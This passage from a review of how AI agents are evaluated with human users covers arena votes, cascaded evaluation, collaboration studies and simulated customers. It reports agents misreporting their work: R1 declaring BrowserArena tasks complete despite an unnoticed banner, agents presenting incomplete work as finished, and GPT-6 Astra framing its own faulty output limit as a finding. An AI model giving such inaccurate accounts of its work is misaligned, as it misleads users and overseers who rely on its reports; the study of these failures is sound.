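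This is reassuring about the direction of the votes, though the sample is small. It is less reassuring about whether the votes were right, because the new participants spent an average of 57 seconds on each comparison. In that time they could notice that one agent got stuck, but they could hardly check an answer about trains to Barry Docks.

The researchers also gave the 25 comparisons to two language models. GPT-4o matched the original votes 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. They conclude that there is a sizable gap between human and model preferences, but the gap appears only in comparison with the 100% figure, which leaves out ties. With ties included, GPT-4o matched the original votes slightly more often than the new human majority did. Each of the 25 tasks accounts for four percentage points, so none of these differences is very reliable. GPT-4o's agreement also depended heavily on what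 it was shown, rising to 79% with only the text log of the agents' steps and falling to 48% with only the animations.

Wang and colleagues had three people independently label 100 recorded runs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness.

Outside judges are also limited because they didn't set the task. In Kovuru and Jannu's design, the submitter's vote counts only if no independent judge has voted. This rule guards against people who try to promote a favourite, but it also discards the opinion of the one person who knows what the instruction meant. In the magenta table game, an independent judge might well have rated two agents equal when one lifted the keyboard and the other lifted the aeroplane.

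### Whether the votes give the right order

*RoboArena* is unusual in having something to check its ranking against. Its evaluators all used the same model of robot arm, and a central server assigned each of them two of seven control programs at a time. They arranged some objects, wrote an instruction, ran one program, put the objects back as close to their original positions as possible, and ran the other. They then gave each program a progress score from 0 to 100, said which they preferred and explained why. They made 612 such comparisons, with instructions that ranged from moving cups to dusting and unplugging things.

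After each comparison, the evaluators also ran the other five programs on the same task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 runs. The researchers ranked the programs by their average progress scores across all these runs and used this ranking as the reference. They compared it with rankings from two methods that needed fewer runs, the pairwise votes and a conventional centralised test from earlier work, which had 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per program. The ranking from the votes matched the reference considerably better, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

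The comparison somewhat favours the votes, because they came from the same tasks and scenes as the reference, and evaluators had voted on two sevenths of the reference runs. The centralised test used other tasks, so some of its disagreement with the reference may reflect the choice of tasks rather than the quality of the test. The study does show that two runs per task can recover nearly the same ranking as seven. There is also a good argument that hundreds of freely chosen tasks are a better standard than 17 fixed ones for programs meant to work anywhere.

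Free choice of tasks creates a difficulty for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats every comparison as equally informative. If A succeeds at 70% of moderately hard tasks and B at 40%, and their successes are independent, A alone succeeds 42% of the time and B alone 12%. On easy tasks, where they succeed 98% and 95% of the time, A alone succeeds 4.9% of the time and B alone 1.9%. Nearly all the easy comparisons are ones in which both succeed, and the vote then turns on something else. The researchers therefore sorted comparisons into groups $t$ and used

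$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, q_{A,t}\,(1-q_{B,t}),$$

where $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$ and $q_{A,t}$ is A's chance of success there. Nobody labels the groups. The fitting procedure infers them from the votes, along with each program's strengths and weaknesses.

This model matched the reference better than the ordinary one, but it is very flexible. With the default of 60 groups, seven programs have 420 separate adjustments, which the researchers had to estimate from only 612 votes. A penalty on large adjustments keeps the model stable, but the individual adjustments can't be very reliable.

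Laboratories have a reason to contribute comparisons, because each comparison earns them a credit they can spend on having others test their own programs. The researchers did not study what would happen if an evaluator voted dishonestly. The design also makes controlled experiments hard, because evaluators work in different places with their own tables and lighting. They can't, for example, change only the camera angle to find out whether it causes a program to fail.

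### What voters reward

Judging a data-science report is much harder than checking whether a cup is in a bowl. On Sun and colleagues' platform, the user selects one language model and the platform adds another. Both models work with the same tools. The platform shows their analyses in random positions, so the user doesn't know which one came from the model they selected.

Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 won 324 of its 366 comparisons and came first with a rating of 1,858. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 1,725. A 133-point gap corresponds to odds of $10^{133/400}$, or about 2.15 to 1, so Opus 5 should win about 68% of comparisons between the two.

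Users could also tick reasons for their choice, and did so in 1,751 votes.

| Reason for preferring the winner | Share of votes with a reason |
|---|---|
| More complete | 60.9% |
| More accurate | 48.5% |
| Better charts | 31.8% |
| Better report | 23.8% |
| Better code | 18.2% |
| Faster | 11.1% |

The models' ranking depends on the reason voters gave for their choice. GPT-5.6 Sol did best in votes that cited accuracy, and Opus 5 did best in those that cited completeness or charts. A user who cares only about accuracy might therefore do better with GPT-5.6 Sol, the runner-up, provided that voters could recognise accuracy.

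People don't always know why they prefer something, so Sun and colleagues also measured nine features of each analysis, such as its running time and the number of charts. They added the differences between the two analyses to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\delta + \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_j \alpha_j z_j\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns a strength difference into a probability, $\delta$ accounts for any tendency to choose the analysis in position A, $z_j$ is the standardised difference in feature $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight of that feature. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of charts multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, which turns an even match into a 63% chance. The corresponding multipliers for tables and running time were 1.58 and 1.59. The numbers of words and pages had no clear effect once the model included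 the other features, so voters were not simply favouring longer analyses.

### The objection that voters reward presentation

An agent may win votes with attractive charts and a confident summary even when its answer is wrong. Reports on Sun and colleagues' platform averaged 13 pages, and users who need an agent's help may not be able to check every calculation in a report.

Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the comparisons. In 37 of them, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 of these 37 cases (40.5%), while the three judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. In one case, the user preferred an analysis of survival times with better charts. All three judges chose the other analysis, and two of them gave reasons that are important in medical statistics but that most people would never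 notice. They explained that it properly accounted for people whose outcome was still unknown and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

This is the most direct evidence for the objection, but it has two weaknesses. With 37 cases, the 95% interval for the users' figure runs from about 26% to 57%, so their choices may have been unrelated to correctness. The judges also decided which report was more correct, so their high scores partly show that they acted on their own opinions, and some of the users' "wrong" choices may have been right. A stronger test would plant known errors in one of two reports, or show users the same analysis with and without its charts.

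Across 500 comparisons, the judges agreed with users about two thirds of the time. Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of cases and the judges in 56.7%, while the judges favoured analyses with many tool calls more than users did. The judges' rankings of the 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64. Replacing users with these judges would reduce the preference for figures but introduce the judges' own preferences.

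The effect is not limited to data-science reports. Voters in arenas for chat models tend to prefer longer answers.

One answer to the objection is that presentation is part of the job. A manager who has to explain a result to others may be right to prefer the report with clear charts, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for. The same applies to robots. In 11% of *RoboArena*'s comparisons, the preference did not follow the progress scores, sometimes because the scores were equal. One evaluator preferred a program that went straight to a drawer and closed it over one that got distracted by plastic food on the way. Anyone who had to use the robot would probably agree. But this defence only covers cases in which the user can see that the work is sound, because a report with a wrong conclusion isn't useful even if its charts are good.

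Wang and colleagues found that correctness was the main influence on users' preferences, followed by the quality of the process, such as whether the agent recovered from its mistakes. Their leaderboard is consistent with this finding. The table lists six of the 12 agents.

| Agent | Rating | Tasks judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 52.3% |
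| Operator | 1,064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1,043 | 41.8% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 8.6% |

Across all 12 agents, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.96. However, the same users voted and judged correctness, so a user fooled by a plausible result would have marked it correct and voted for it. It also helps that many computer tasks are easy to check, for example by looking for the CV in the Slack channel.

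Researchers can also correct for presentation statistically by adding features such as length to the ranking model and comparing agents as though those features were equal. Chatbot Arena calls this style control. The correction can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if better models write longer answers because they cover more of the question, it underrates them. It seems sensible to publish rankings with and without the correction and to be suspicious of any model whose position differs between them.

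Checking that voters pay attention cannot rule out mistaken votes, because careful readers can still believe a false statement. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes an arena where people at a machine-learning conference and online voted between anonymous chat models. A vote counted only if the voter had time to read both answers. In the second round, 1,319 of 1,444 ordinary votes passed the checks, and voters passed 161 of 167 attention tests, so most voters were probably reading the answers.

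For this reason, agents that wrongly report success are a particular problem. *BrowserArena* ran 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page. According to the language model that reviewed the logs, R1 never noticed the banner, yet it declared 53.75% of the tasks complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the banner every time and declared 2.5% complete. The paper describes R1's reports as misleading. Some may have been accurate, since R1 worked from the page's underlying text and could perhaps read headlines behind the banner. The reviewing model recorded only whether R1 said it had finished. If many of the reports were false, though, they could have helped R1 to the top of a ranking by voters who spent little time checking.

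### Users who watch but cannot steer

In several of these arenas, users can't guide the agents after writing the instruction. Participants in *BrowserArena* saw nothing until both agents had stopped. Users in Wang and colleagues' arena could watch the agents work, and those on Sun and colleagues' platform could stop a slow run, but neither group could correct an agent by telling it, for example, that they wanted evening trains when it was looking up morning ones.

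Letting users steer the agents after the first message would undermine the comparison. If only one agent misunderstands the request, a correction makes sense only for that agent, and the two then have different instructions. Sending the correction to both would confuse the one that had understood. So the vote compares how well agents work alone from a single message, which may favour an agent that guesses well over one that would respond better to guidance.

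Arena, which supplied the website votes for Chi and colleagues' study, now ranks agents without pairwise votes. It randomly assigns one model to each session and lets the user work with it normally. The ranking combines the user's approval or disapproval, praise and complaints in the messages, whether the user accepts the agent's attempts to fix mistakes, and two measures of technical errors. A model's score is how far its average results are above or below the average across models.

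Random assignment makes first requests equally difficult, on average, for every model. Later requests depend on how the session has gone, so the mix of tasks can again differ between models. The method collects far more data than paired votes, with 160,480 tasks in one week. But it relies on users noticing faults, and Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished.

Arena's records suggest that people want to steer the agent. In most opening messages, users delegate a whole task, but after seeing the first response, they take back control far more often than they delegate more.

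## Measuring a whole session of joint work

When people steer an agent, each request depends on how the agent handled the previous one, and the success rate per instruction can miss what matters to the user. Suppose one agent tidies a spreadsheet correctly after a single request, while another needs five small instructions and carries out each one perfectly. Both have a success rate of 100%, but the person who wrote five instructions did most of the thinking. If an agent deletes a formula and restores it when the user complains, it has one failure and one success, but the user has gained nothing.

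### A score for the pair

One solution is to score the person and the agent together. Suhr, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions*, introduced CerealBar, the card game that Suhr and Artzi later used to train agents on live feedback. The setter is called the leader and the solver the follower. Both walk around a simulated landscape and select cards by stepping on them. They earn a point when they have selected exactly three cards, no two of which share a colour, shape or number of symbols. Three new cards then replace those, and the pair gets extra turns. If they select a wrong card, they can't score until one of them steps on it again to deselect it.

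The leader sees the whole map, while the follower sees only what is in front of them but can take more steps per turn. The leader decides who fetches which card. In one game, the leader told the follower to walk towards the yellow hearts but not pick them up yet, because the leader wanted to get another card first. Following that instruction earned nothing by itself and was useful only because it put the follower in the right place for the next one.

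The researchers ran 109 games with an agent as follower and 105 with a human follower, without telling leaders which kind they had. Pairs with an agent averaged 6.2 points, while human pairs averaged 12.7. Leaders adapted to the agent by writing shorter instructions (8.5 words on average, compared with 12.3 for human followers) and using about half as many different words. They also said they could easily tell the agent from a person and found it frustrating.

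The agent's pairs therefore scored 49% as much as human pairs. This ratio doesn't measure how useful the agent was compared with a human follower, because leaders can collect cards themselves and the comparison did not include leaders playing alone. If a leader alone would score 3 points, the agent added 3.2 points and a human follower 9.7, so the agent was a third as useful. If a leader alone would score 5, it was only about a sixth as useful. The agent also had the advantage of seeing the whole map, which human followers could not. At least one leader noticed this and wrote instructions that only named the cards.

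### Restarting at successive points

Replaying a recorded game with a new follower is difficult because early mistakes make later instructions meaningless. For example, an instruction to leave a card and take the next one makes no sense if the follower has already taken that card by mistake. When Suhr and colleagues ran their best agent through whole recorded games, 82% of the instructions became impossible to follow. Testing every instruction from its correct starting position would avoid this problem, but the agent would never have to cope with its own mistakes.

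Their compromise, cascaded evaluation, starts the agent at the recorded position before each instruction in turn and lets it continue to the end of the game. A game with three instructions gives three runs, which cover instructions 1 to 3, instructions 2 and 3, and instruction 3 alone. The score for a game with $N$ instructions is the average share of the remaining instructions that the agent follows,

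$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{N-i+1},$$

where $c_i$ is the number it follows correctly when it starts at instruction $i$. The researchers calculated the share of the remaining points in the same way.

Suppose agents A and B can both follow the third instruction from its correct starting position but fail the other two, and neither follows any instruction when it plays the whole game. The usual tests give them equal scores. But when they start at the second instruction, both fail it and only B recovers to follow the third. A's cascaded score is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 33%, and B's is (0 + ½ + 1)/3, or 50%.

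The method gives late instructions much more weight because they appear in more runs. With three instructions, the last one accounts for 61% of the score and the first for 11%. A user who gives up after a bad early failure would weight the instructions differently, so the score is better for comparing agents than for predicting how sessions will go.

On single instructions in the test games, the agent selected the right cards 58.4% of the time, but in cascaded runs it followed only 15.4% of the remaining instructions. The choice of test also affected which training method looked better. The researchers had trained the agent on extra examples that began in the wrong place, to teach it to recover. Without those examples, its accuracy at selecting cards on single instructions rose from 58.2% to 59.4%, but its share of the points fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. These differences are small, but a team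 that tested only single instructions would have had no reason to keep the recovery training.

Cascaded evaluation still uses a recorded leader, who carries on with the original plan whatever the follower does. Over a whole game with recorded leaders, the agent averaged 0.62 points, compared with 6.66 for a program that repeated the original follower's actions. With live leaders, it averaged 6.2, compared with 12.7 for human followers. The agent's score therefore rose from 9% to 49% of the score it was compared with. Some of the gain may have come from more skilled leaders, since human pairs did much better in the live test than in the recordings. But a live leader can also deselect a wrong card after seeing the follower take it, and change the plan. In DeepMind's Playroom, where games had about one instruction each, success rates were almost the same with replayed and live setters.

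### What to judge, and who should judge it

Unlike games, most joint work has no points to count. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) developed the HALIE framework for choosing what to measure instead in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They studied language models that help people write or solve puzzles, not agents that act in an environment, but their three distinctions apply to both.

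Researchers can evaluate the process of working together or only the final output. They can get judgments from the person who took part or from a third party, which may be a program. They can also measure quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment. For example, a reader can think a story is well written and still not like it.

These choices give eight combinations. The table shows the measures for one of HALIE's tasks, in which people wrote metaphors with a model's help.

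| What is judged | By whom | Quality | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The user | Helpfulness | Enjoyment |
| Process | A third party | Number of requests to the model | None |
| Final output | The user | Helpfulness | Satisfaction |
| Final output | A third party | Aptness | Interestingness |

Ordinary benchmarks use only one of the eight, a third party's judgement of the output's quality. Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 sessions with four models on five tasks and found that this judgement could predict the others poorly. The model that did worst without a user sometimes matched or beat the rest when people worked with it. The survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) reports that users' ratings in HALIE's experiments differed significantly from those of outside annotators.

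### Working without taking turns

In CerealBar, the leader and follower take turns, but people who write a document together usually don't. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) describes software that lets a person and an agent work on the same document at the same time. Either can edit it or send several messages without waiting for a reply. Because a language model can't see the document change as a person can, the software notifies the agent when the document changes, a message arrives, one of the agent's private searches returns something, or nothing has happened for a while. The agent then decides whether to act, write to the person or wait.

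In the main test with real users, 99 people completed 150 sessions with an agent running on GPT-4o. Fifty sessions were for planning a trip, 50 for analysing a table of data, and 50 for writing the related-work section of an academic paper, which describes earlier research. The researchers recruited people with relevant expertise or a practical need for the result. Afterwards, the users rated the result and the experience of working with the agent. They also compared their joint result with what an agent had produced alone from the initial request.

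| | Travel plan | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint result preferred to the agent's own | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| Satisfaction with working together (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| Balance of initiative (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Users' actions made directly in the workspace | 24% | 32% | 21% |

In the related-work sessions, users preferred the joint text in two thirds of the comparisons, but their satisfaction with the collaboration was barely above neutral. An evaluation of the finished text alone would have missed this difference. The users often knew the field well and had firm views on how to organise the papers, so they had to dictate the work step by step.

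The preference for joint results is less impressive than it looks, because the agent working alone had only the initial request, while the joint result also drew on everything the user said and wrote later. Users may also have favoured a text they had helped to write. Testing whether the agent was worth using would have required a further comparison with people doing the same tasks without it.

Balance of initiative measures how evenly the two sides directed the work. A language model marked the messages that moved the task forward or established something both sides needed to know. If the person wrote a share $p$ of those messages, the balance is

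$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The initiative score is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side took all the initiative. A 30–70 split gives 0.88 and a 16–84 split gives 0.63, but the score doesn't show which side led. A higher score isn't always better. Users were most satisfied in data analysis, but initiative there was only moderately balanced, probably because users were happy to ask questions and let the agent write the code.

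People made sure that all 150 sessions produced a result, so the completion rate could not distinguish good sessions from bad ones. When the researchers reviewed the sessions, they found communication failures in 65% of them, such as an agent not mentioning that it had finished, and failures to keep track of the situation in 40%, such as an agent asking the same question again. A user can make up for such failures and still end up with a good travel plan.

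To test whether working at the same time helped, Shao and colleagues had professional travel planners and data analysts use the same agent with and without enforced turns. Travel planners' satisfaction was 3.95 without turns and 3.55 with them, a statistically significant difference. For each kind of task, 70% preferred the version without turns. This is weaker evidence, because with 20 comparisons per task, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

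### Ratings from people with their own projects

Someone who plans a trip for a study may never take it. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) instead studied about 15,000 people who were using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Each time the agent stopped, the chat window showed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, or about 5%, and gave an average of 4.07 stars.

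The researchers randomly assigned a version of the agent to each new conversation. Users rated the agent 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven related benchmarks. The benchmark results and user ratings differed most for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19% higher on the benchmark but 17.9% lower in the ratings. Some of the comparisons by task may be based on as few as 35 ratings, so their figures are rough.

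The logs contain a possible explanation. With GPT-5, users sent 32% fewer messages and pushed code (uploaded changes to a shared copy of the project) 16% less often. Chen and colleagues conclude that people gave up earlier, which is plausible given the low ratings. But message counts are hard to interpret without reading the messages. Fewer messages could also mean that an agent needs less help. In 20 low-rated sessions that the researchers read, users often sent many messages because something kept failing. Yet when the agent showed users its plan, the researchers treated an increase in messages as a sign of engagement.

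Fifteen features of each session, including the user's tone and whether they pushed code, predicted ratings poorly. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the real ratings, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Three language models that read the whole session did worse. Researchers therefore still have to ask users how satisfied they are.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless used the predictions to include unrated sessions, with the same kind of correction as PPI++, and report confidence intervals about 40% narrower. That is surprisingly large. With 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, a correlation of 0.29 should multiply the width of an interval by

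$$\sqrt{1-\frac{0.29^2}{1+1/20}} \approx 0.96,$$

a reduction of only 4%. A 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. One possible reason is that the prediction model had trained on some of the same ratings, which would make the intervals too narrow. This matters because two of the findings, that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that they liked seeing the agent's plan, were statistically significant only with the predictions.

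The ratings may also leave out some of the most dissatisfied users. People who rated sessions tended to send more messages than those who didn't, and someone who leaves after one bad answer may never rate the session. Rated and unrated sessions were otherwise similar, including in agent failures and user sentiment.

### Would an employer accept the work?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged models by the standards it applies to its own staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, which had 11 tasks drawn from work at Epoch, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Six models attempted the tasks without human guidance. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Epoch would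 have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard either, not even the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

A score of 65% doesn't show how much work the model saves, because the remaining faults might take five minutes to fix, or longer than doing the task from scratch. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee would have to notice the mistake, then correct the limit and rerun the experiment. To measure usefulness in joint work, Epoch would need to record how long employees take to turn such drafts into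 acceptable work, and how long they take to do the work without a draft.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. These decisions are better evidence of what the model can do on this task than a score. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average score down, so future averages may understate progress.

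### Time, corrections and giving up

The most useful measures beyond success need different sources of information.

| Measure | Definition | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | Time the person spends instructing, reading, checking and repairing | Logs, plus questions about work outside the software |
| Elapsed time | Time from the first request to an accepted result | Logs, if the person marks the result as accepted |
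| Corrections | Messages and edits that repair or redirect the agent's work | Logs, once someone has separated them from new requests |
| Effort | How demanding the session felt | Questions to the person |
| Abandoned sessions | Share of sessions that end without an acceptable result | Logs show when the person stopped, but the reason requires a question |
| Willingness to reuse | Whether the person would choose the agent again for such a task | Questions; logs show only whether they came back |

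Active time can be much shorter than elapsed time, because an agent can work for an hour while its user has lunch. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) counted active time. It randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight active hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR chose the task, so the result doesn't show how much time people would save on their own work.

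Average time per task is misleading if researchers leave out abandoned sessions. Suppose users of agent A finish 90 of 100 tasks in an average of 20 minutes each, and users of agent B finish only the 50 easiest, in an average of 12 minutes each. If people spend 30 minutes on each task they abandon, both groups spend 2,100 minutes in total, or about 23 minutes per finished task with A and 42 with B. Counting only the finished tasks would make B look faster.

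Logs can also make a successful session look abandoned. A user who closes the window without pushing any code may have given up, or may have wanted only an explanation of a bug and got it. A short question at the end would settle this, but people who leave in frustration are unlikely to answer. Researchers can later contact a random sample of those who didn't answer, though by then they may not remember the session well.

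Willingness to reuse is easy to ask about, and HALIE included a question about it for its chat task, but people may say yes out of politeness. Return visits are more convincing than stated willingness when users have a real choice. An employee may keep using an agent they dislike because it is the only one the company pays for.

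## Replacing live participants with simulated users

To measure joint work without a person sitting through the whole session, researchers can use a simulated user. Unlike a replayed setter, it can answer the agent's questions, and it can repeat the same conversation as often as researchers like. For customer service tasks, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a language model play customers with goals fixed in advance. Newer benchmarks, such as *T1-Bench* (2026), still use this design.

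### How τ-bench works

τ-bench has two settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can't see the database directly. It has 15 tools for looking things up and making changes, and a written policy that says, for instance, that a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The simulated customer sees only its own instructions and the conversation.

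In one task, the language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instructions add that she is in debt, sad and "very brief". A good agent finds the order, tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchanges $41.64, and returns the bottle.

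In this task, when the model ends the conversation, a program checks that the database shows the bottle returned and nothing else changed, and that the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look up anything and word its replies in any way that includes those numbers. It can also pass when it should fail, for example by returning the bottle before the customer has confirmed, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the right state.

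This check works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't say how Mei wanted her refund, the model playing her might choose a different method in each run, and the program would fail an agent for doing what its customer asked. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times and kept rewriting unclear instructions. As a result, the goals state a preference for every choice that might come up, which makes them read strangely.

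Repetition also allows a test of consistency. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimated chance that it would succeed $k$ times out of $k$ is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, the chance that two of those runs picked at random both succeeded is 15/28, or 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time. A live test could hardly measure this consistency, because people don't make the same request eight times as though it were new.

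The successor, τ²-bench, adds customer support for a telephone company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that both the agent and the simulated customer have tools there, as in a real support call where the customer has to change a setting on their own phone.

### A person in the customer's place

In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, each of the 451 participants read the task in a side panel, typed messages to the agent, entered a stop command when the task seemed finished, and then completed a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The agent, which always ran on GPT-5.2, also served 31 simulated customers, each played by a different language model.

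The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It did worse with four models trained specially to imitate users or sound human than it did with people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. If a simulated customer gives the wrong destination, for example, the agent can't book the right flight.

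The 14-point difference between 63.6% and 77.8% is larger than the usual error because it compares people with the most favourable of 31 simulators. The human figure may be a little high, because the researchers kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. This mostly excludes people who ignored half their instructions, though a real shop would have to serve them.

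The simulated customers also wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The simulated customer gave the same details in a full sentence and added, unprompted, that it didn't remember the order number. Later it confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

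In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person twice wrote "Wrong reservation", while the simulated customer apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to another reservation. GPT-4o could also be too dramatic. While exchanging luggage, it wrote "maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today", which few people would say to a shop's chatbot.

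Zhou and colleagues argue that these habits make the agent's work easier. That is plausible, since an agent that gets every detail at the start never has to ask for one. But the comparison doesn't show which habits matter. Politeness may make little difference. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling the simulated customer to be less polite lowered the agent's success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations out of 90 (18 tasks, run five times each).

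### Putting a number on realism

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. For each habit, they compare the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o's rate for politeness is 49.0% and people's is 15.3%, which gives a similarity score of 48. Its rate for short messages is 1.0%, which gives a score of only 7. The researchers average such scores within four groups of habits: style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to problems. The index is the average of the four group scores and two others. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with the model match those with people, and the other measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's.

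The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the human groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models did not always simulate customers better. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older, smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

The similarity formula compares averages, so it can't detect a lack of variety among simulated customers. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of messages, the politeness score would be perfect, even though some real customers say please every time and others never do.

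### When success rates match

A simulator can also match the overall success rate while being wrong about every kind of task. *Lost in Simulation* measures this with a calibration error, which compares success rates at each level of difficulty:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|.$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose half the conversations are about hard tasks, on which the agent succeeds 40% of the time with people and 20% with simulated customers. The other half are about easy tasks, with success rates of 60% and 80%. Both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is

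$$0.5 \times |40 - 20| + 0.5 \times |60 - 80| = 20 \text{ points}.$$

For the study, the researchers ran each of the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, about 5 points lower, but the calibration error was 15.1. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

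Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent tends to do better when it retries tasks that were picked for its earlier failures. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row. Chance also affects the finding that 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level when the simulated customer became less polite. A task with a 50% success rate changes level between two sets of five runs about 75% of the time, even when the customer stays the same.

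In the larger study, Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators, which evens out the luck of single runs. The calibration error between their groups of people was 8.1 points, which gives an idea of how much error to expect by chance. The error was 9.6 with GPT-4o as the customer and 8.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as between people, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the User-Sim Index. A simulated customer can therefore write quite unlike a person and still give about the right success rates, at least for this agent. For estimating how often an agent succeeds, calibration error is a better basis for choosing a simulator than the index.

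The choice of simulator can substantially change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Scores varied by only about 3 points from run to run, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have been trained on the published tasks. A company that changed simulators between tests could mistake such a difference for an improvement in its agent.

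Conclusions that don't depend on the exact rate may be more reliable. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested one agent on 60 tasks with four different simulated users. The agent did better with each of them than it did alone.

### Dialect, age and country

*Lost in Simulation* recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. The researchers removed names and personality from the task instructions and asked participants to write as they normally would. Each person did four of the 18 tasks. In the United States, the study compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, based on how participants described themselves.

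| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
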